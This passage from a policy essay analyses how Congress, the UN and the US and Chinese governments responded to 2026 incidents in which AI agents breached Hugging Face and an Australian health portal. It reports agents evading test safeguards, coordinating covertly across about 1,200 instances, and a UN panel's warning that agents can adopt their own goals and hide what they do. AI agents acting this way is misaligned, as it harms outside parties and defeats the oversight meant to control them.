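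That is not necessarily slow. Even when Congress already had a bill to work from, it took about three months to amend the drug laws after the thalidomide story broke in 1962, and nearly 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill.

### How much did the incidents cause?

The state investigations are the strongest evidence that the incidents caused a political response. The attorneys general named the Hugging Face breach in their letter, and Alabama subpoenaed documents about it. Some of these officials were already concerned about OpenAI's chatbots and children, which may have made them quicker to act, but that concern can't explain why they asked for records about the breach.

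The timing of the July "kill switch" bill also suggests that the breach prompted its introduction. But two days is little time to write a bill, so its sponsors may already have had much of the text. If so, the breach determined when they introduced it and perhaps how much attention it received, but not what was in it.

The evidence is weaker for the Senate negotiations, which were reportedly driven largely by the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared that the company was losing control of its technology. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the danger in early September. Solender dates new bipartisan efforts to the following week, almost seven weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure.

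The content of the Senate talks also suggests a different cause. Cruz wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, which the agent incidents did not involve. Anthropic had recently acknowledged that people had used its models to try to develop biological weapons. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* that this admission and the researcher's departure both added to calls for regulation. Before the researcher resigned, Cruz's committee had already planned to consider AI legislation ahead of the August recess, though he cancelled the session to concentrate on child safety.

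The resignation and the incidents may not be separate causes. AI researchers understood the July disclosures better than most voters did, and some may have decided to speak out because of them. The incidents would then have influenced Congress through a few insiders, even if public opinion hardly moved. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would resemble how FDA officials used the 1937 poisonings, and it fits Birkland's account of policy fields that experts dominate.

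Several other factors influenced public opinion. Workers' fear for their jobs rose by seven points, more than the change in answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life, and this rise has little to do with agents breaking into websites. Local disputes over data centres were prominent in the election campaign. Company leaders were also warning about their own products, and some called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. In mid-September, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked a poll to "warnings from industry figures".

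A pollster could separate these influences with an experiment like those on cyber-attacks, by showing one random group a report on the Hugging Face breach, another a report on AI and jobs, and a third an unrelated story. Without such a study, researchers can use the national polls to rule out a large rise in general pessimism, but not to measure how much of people's existing concern comes from rogue agents.

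Solender argues that Congress now cooperates across party lines mostly in crises, which is a more general reason to expect the incidents to matter. His examples are the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety that Congress passed in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. But most of the infrastructure law had nothing to do with either crisis, and President Biden supported all three laws. The 2026 incidents gave reformers a stronger argument, several bills to use it for and a few Republican allies, but the president at the time, whose signature they needed, was calling the danger a hoax.

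## The international response to the 2026 AI agent incidents

While Congress debated its bills, governments discussed the AI agent incidents with one another. The most concrete result by 6 December was a channel for the United States and China to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Most of the forums governments used already existed when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, so their existence is not evidence of the incidents' effect.

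### What existed before July 2026

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 led to others in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), but none of the four produced a binding rule. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans for their most powerful models. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration. In New Delhi, the hosts stressed economic development and access to AI more than catastrophic risk.

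The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, neither of which can make rules. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes annual reports on non-military AI and shorter briefs on particular topics. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against them. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026).

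The United States and China had also agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to begin a new round of discussions on AI safety, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026).

### September at the United Nations

On 21 September the scientific panel published its first brief, on AI agents and the Hugging Face breach. The agents had got around the safeguards on a test and coordinated through an internal software tool not designed for that purpose. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

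The panel thought both sides in the argument over the causes were partly right. Companies had lacked basic cybersecurity practices, as the industry's critics maintained. But the panel warned that current training methods can also produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Companies can correct the cybersecurity failures with methods that other industries already use, but the panel was unsure whether today's safeguards would work on agents able to understand them and plan around them.

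The General Assembly's annual debate began that week. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements, up from five in September 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The increase is weak evidence of the incidents' effect, because the 2022 debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A count from September 2025 would be a much better baseline.

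On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. Four people from outside government briefed the members, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what each asked for.

- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them.
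- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, fast incident reports, and secure channels for sharing information about threats.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify commitments, and a notification system for incidents that affect global security.
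- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents had attacked, suggested making companies share the full records of what their agents do.

All four wanted better reporting of incidents, but Delangue's version would reveal the most. A company could comply with a notification system by sending officials a short summary, but if it had to share an agent's full record, outside researchers could check the company's explanation.

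### The channel between Washington and Beijing

President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington that same week. On 25 and 26 September the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

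The agreement on AI incidents leaves out most of what the Chernobyl notification convention settled.

| | Notification convention, 1986 | US–China channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a government must report | An accident that may send significant radioactive material into another country | Not stated |
| What the warning must contain | Time, place, nature and other listed details | Not stated |
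| Who receives it | Countries that may be affected, and the IAEA | The other government |
| Legal force | Treaty | Political agreement |

Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out the first two gaps the day after the White House announcement. Seven weeks later, the governments had still not publicly explained them or said who would staff the channel and what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche, a writer for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

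It is unclear whether the channel would have carried a warning about any of the 2026 incidents. Hugging Face is an American company, so neither government had an obvious reason to tell the other about the breach. Australia, whose health statistics portal an OpenAI agent entered, is not part of the arrangement. The channel would also be of little use if an American company took as long to tell the US government about a breach as OpenAI took to disclose the Australian one, because the government could not warn Beijing about a breach it did not know about.

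Even so, the channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese power company's network, an early call from Washington might persuade Chinese officials that it was an accident. They would be more likely to believe this if the two sides had already exchanged routine messages.

The incidents probably influenced this agreement, but they did not start the talks. The two governments had decided in May to hold a dialogue, and American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met in September, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy explain in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). The incidents' most likely effect was to give a specific task to what had been a general conversation about risk.

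### Did the dialogue meet?

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the US had held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). They planned another round for November. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected that round to cover methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As far as public reports show, no separate round had taken place by 6 December.

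Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the accounts of what they agreed differ.

- Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" and that they had not defined the term (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).
- Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).
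- The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi calling for coordination to keep AI under human control. It mentions neither guardrails nor military operations.

The military understanding extends a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding concerns what armies do on purpose, so it would not have stopped an agent from escaping a company's test.

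Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new limits as a test of the improved relationship. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

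### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted countries to develop it within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

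Guterres asked governments to start talks but did not present a draft treaty. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade them to meet the deadline. The word "framework" leaves open whether the result would be binding.

Many poorer countries at the summit gave priority instead to getting computers and trained staff, without which they could hardly test AI systems or respond when one failed. Participants proposed that governments, companies and philanthropists help fund regional pools of the chips that run AI. The summit's closing statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asked for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres said 111 of the countries at the July dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion of AI.

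Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states seldom have a say in the rules that affect them. An interviewer asked whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, adding that a kill switch would have to be a condition of buying the service.

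The demands for safety and for computing power can conflict. A country that depends on an American model to run its hospitals may be reluctant to switch it off, and a company may decline to sell to a small market that imposes unusual conditions. But a government with its own engineers and computers could more easily tell whether a model was misbehaving, and carry on without it.

### What the main governments want

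The United States will discuss AI risks with other countries but does not want a global body to make rules about them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI but accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

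The American position has a serious argument behind it. Most of the companies with the strongest models are American, so global rules would fall mainly on them, and governments with no such companies would help write those rules. If the United States could not check whether China was complying, it might slow its own companies for no benefit. Bessent argued that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. The position's weakness is that other countries bear some of the risk. Australia had no say in how OpenAI ran the test that led an agent to an Australian government portal.

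China has asked for more international rules. In July 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. On 17 July 2026, four days before the Hugging Face disclosure, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. He spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control in his opening remarks at the Washington summit, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He repeated the appeal in Shenzhen.

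Xi's speeches do not commit China to any particular rule. China also has a competitive reason to support limits on the most advanced models, since its companies are some months behind the leading American ones. Its willingness to let foreign inspectors examine Chinese models would be a better test of its intentions. Soviet leaders refused to allow such inspections at their atomic sites in 1946.

France and its partners are trying to make rules without waiting for either power. President Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He wanted companies to accept its principles as a condition of selling in their markets.

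Whether that works depends on how much the markets are worth. A company that would have to spend $200 million a year to comply will do so if it makes $1 billion a year in the countries that impose the condition. If it makes only $100 million there, it will do better to leave, and those countries will lose its products. The European Union is large enough to use this kind of pressure, but Barbados would need to join a bigger group of countries.

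### The part citizens played

Citizens had little visible part in any of this. A scientist and three chief executives briefed the Security Council. Officials negotiated the US–China channel, and the leaders of the largest American AI companies attended the White House dinner for Xi. No international protest movement is known to have followed the incidents.

Public opinion may have had an indirect influence, since leaders read polls. An ABC News article describes growing public concern about catastrophe before the two presidents met in Washington, but it gives much more space to industry insiders, including the researcher who resigned from Anthropic and the company leaders who had announced slowdowns. American voters were also worried about AI, but their president rejected global rules.

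Governments can agree to share information without a public campaign. Officials and experts wrote the Chernobyl conventions in much the same way. The lack of a campaign may have more effect on what the agreements contain. Nothing that governments agreed by 6 December gave citizens a new right to see evidence, challenge a decision or claim compensation. Mottley's view that a company should pay for the damage its agents do abroad comes closest to democratic reform, but so far it is only an answer in an interview.

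### Scoring 2026 against the five conditions

The ratings for 2026 are rough judgements, like those for the earlier cases.

| Condition | Chernobyl | Fukushima | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Cross-border harm | Yes | Slight | Slight |
| Aligned interests | Yes, on notification | No | On warnings, but not on limits |
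| Ready solution | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Result by the same stage or later | Two conventions | Voluntary plan | US–China channel |

Governments had forums where they could discuss the incidents in 2026, but they had no equivalent of the IAEA. At the time of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the IAEA had nearly thirty years' experience, a technical staff and a board that could order a draft treaty. The scientific panel can only issue reports, and the Global Dialogue does not meet again until May 2027. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto them.

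The panel published a detailed account within two months, which helped clarify what had caused the incidents. But its members found two causes, poor security and the way companies train agents, so a government that wants to do little can blame poor security and leave training to the companies.

Harm crossed a border in at least one case, that of the Australian portal, but OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The incident gave other governments little to complain about compared with fallout on European farmland.

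The evidence on whether the two powers' interests favour cooperation is mixed, and most of it predates the September agreement. Both had wanted to talk about AI safety since May. But Trump said in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", and both governments treat AI as a source of military and economic strength. Sarah Kreps, who studied how Americans react to cyber-attacks, told ABC News that this "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". In the two-state model, each side would gain from a warning system whatever it believes about the chance of disaster, because the system is a small burden and does not require it to stop racing.

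Governments had several proposals for reporting incidents to draw on, including the OECD's common framework, and Cold War hotlines were an obvious model for a channel between governments. But they had no agreed definition of an AI incident and no text they could turn into a treaty in a few weeks, as they had done with the IAEA's 1985 guidelines. Even the outline of limits on advanced AI is still disputed.

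The episode's scores are closest to Fukushima's, and its result was also similar, a modest measure without legal force. This only weakly supports the five conditions, because anyone scoring the episode now already knows the result. The ratings would be more useful as a forecast. If the ratings are right, governments should find it easier to agree on a definition of an incident and a duty to report it than on any limit to what companies may build.

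### The pace compared with Chernobyl

Counting from the day each event became public gives a fair comparison of speed.

| Step | After Chernobyl (28 April 1986) | After the Hugging Face disclosure (21 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts meet to review or publish an account of the causes | Day 119 | Day 62 |
| Governments order a draft treaty | Day 23 | Not by day 138 |
| First new agreement | Day 151, two treaties | Day 66, US–China channel |

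The UN panel explained the breach in about half the time it took experts to gather in Vienna to review the Chernobyl accident, and the US–China channel came much sooner than the Chernobyl treaties. But experts had finished the text of both treaties by day 109 after the accident, while Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussions on day 125 of the AI episode.

Chernobyl was also a far worse event, and a slower response to a smaller harm does not prove that governments take AI less seriously.

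The full five months end on 21 December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle which incidents the channel covers. If governments met Guterres's deadline, they would have a framework about 16 months after the disclosure, compared with the 21 months it took to agree on safety at sea after the Titanic sank.
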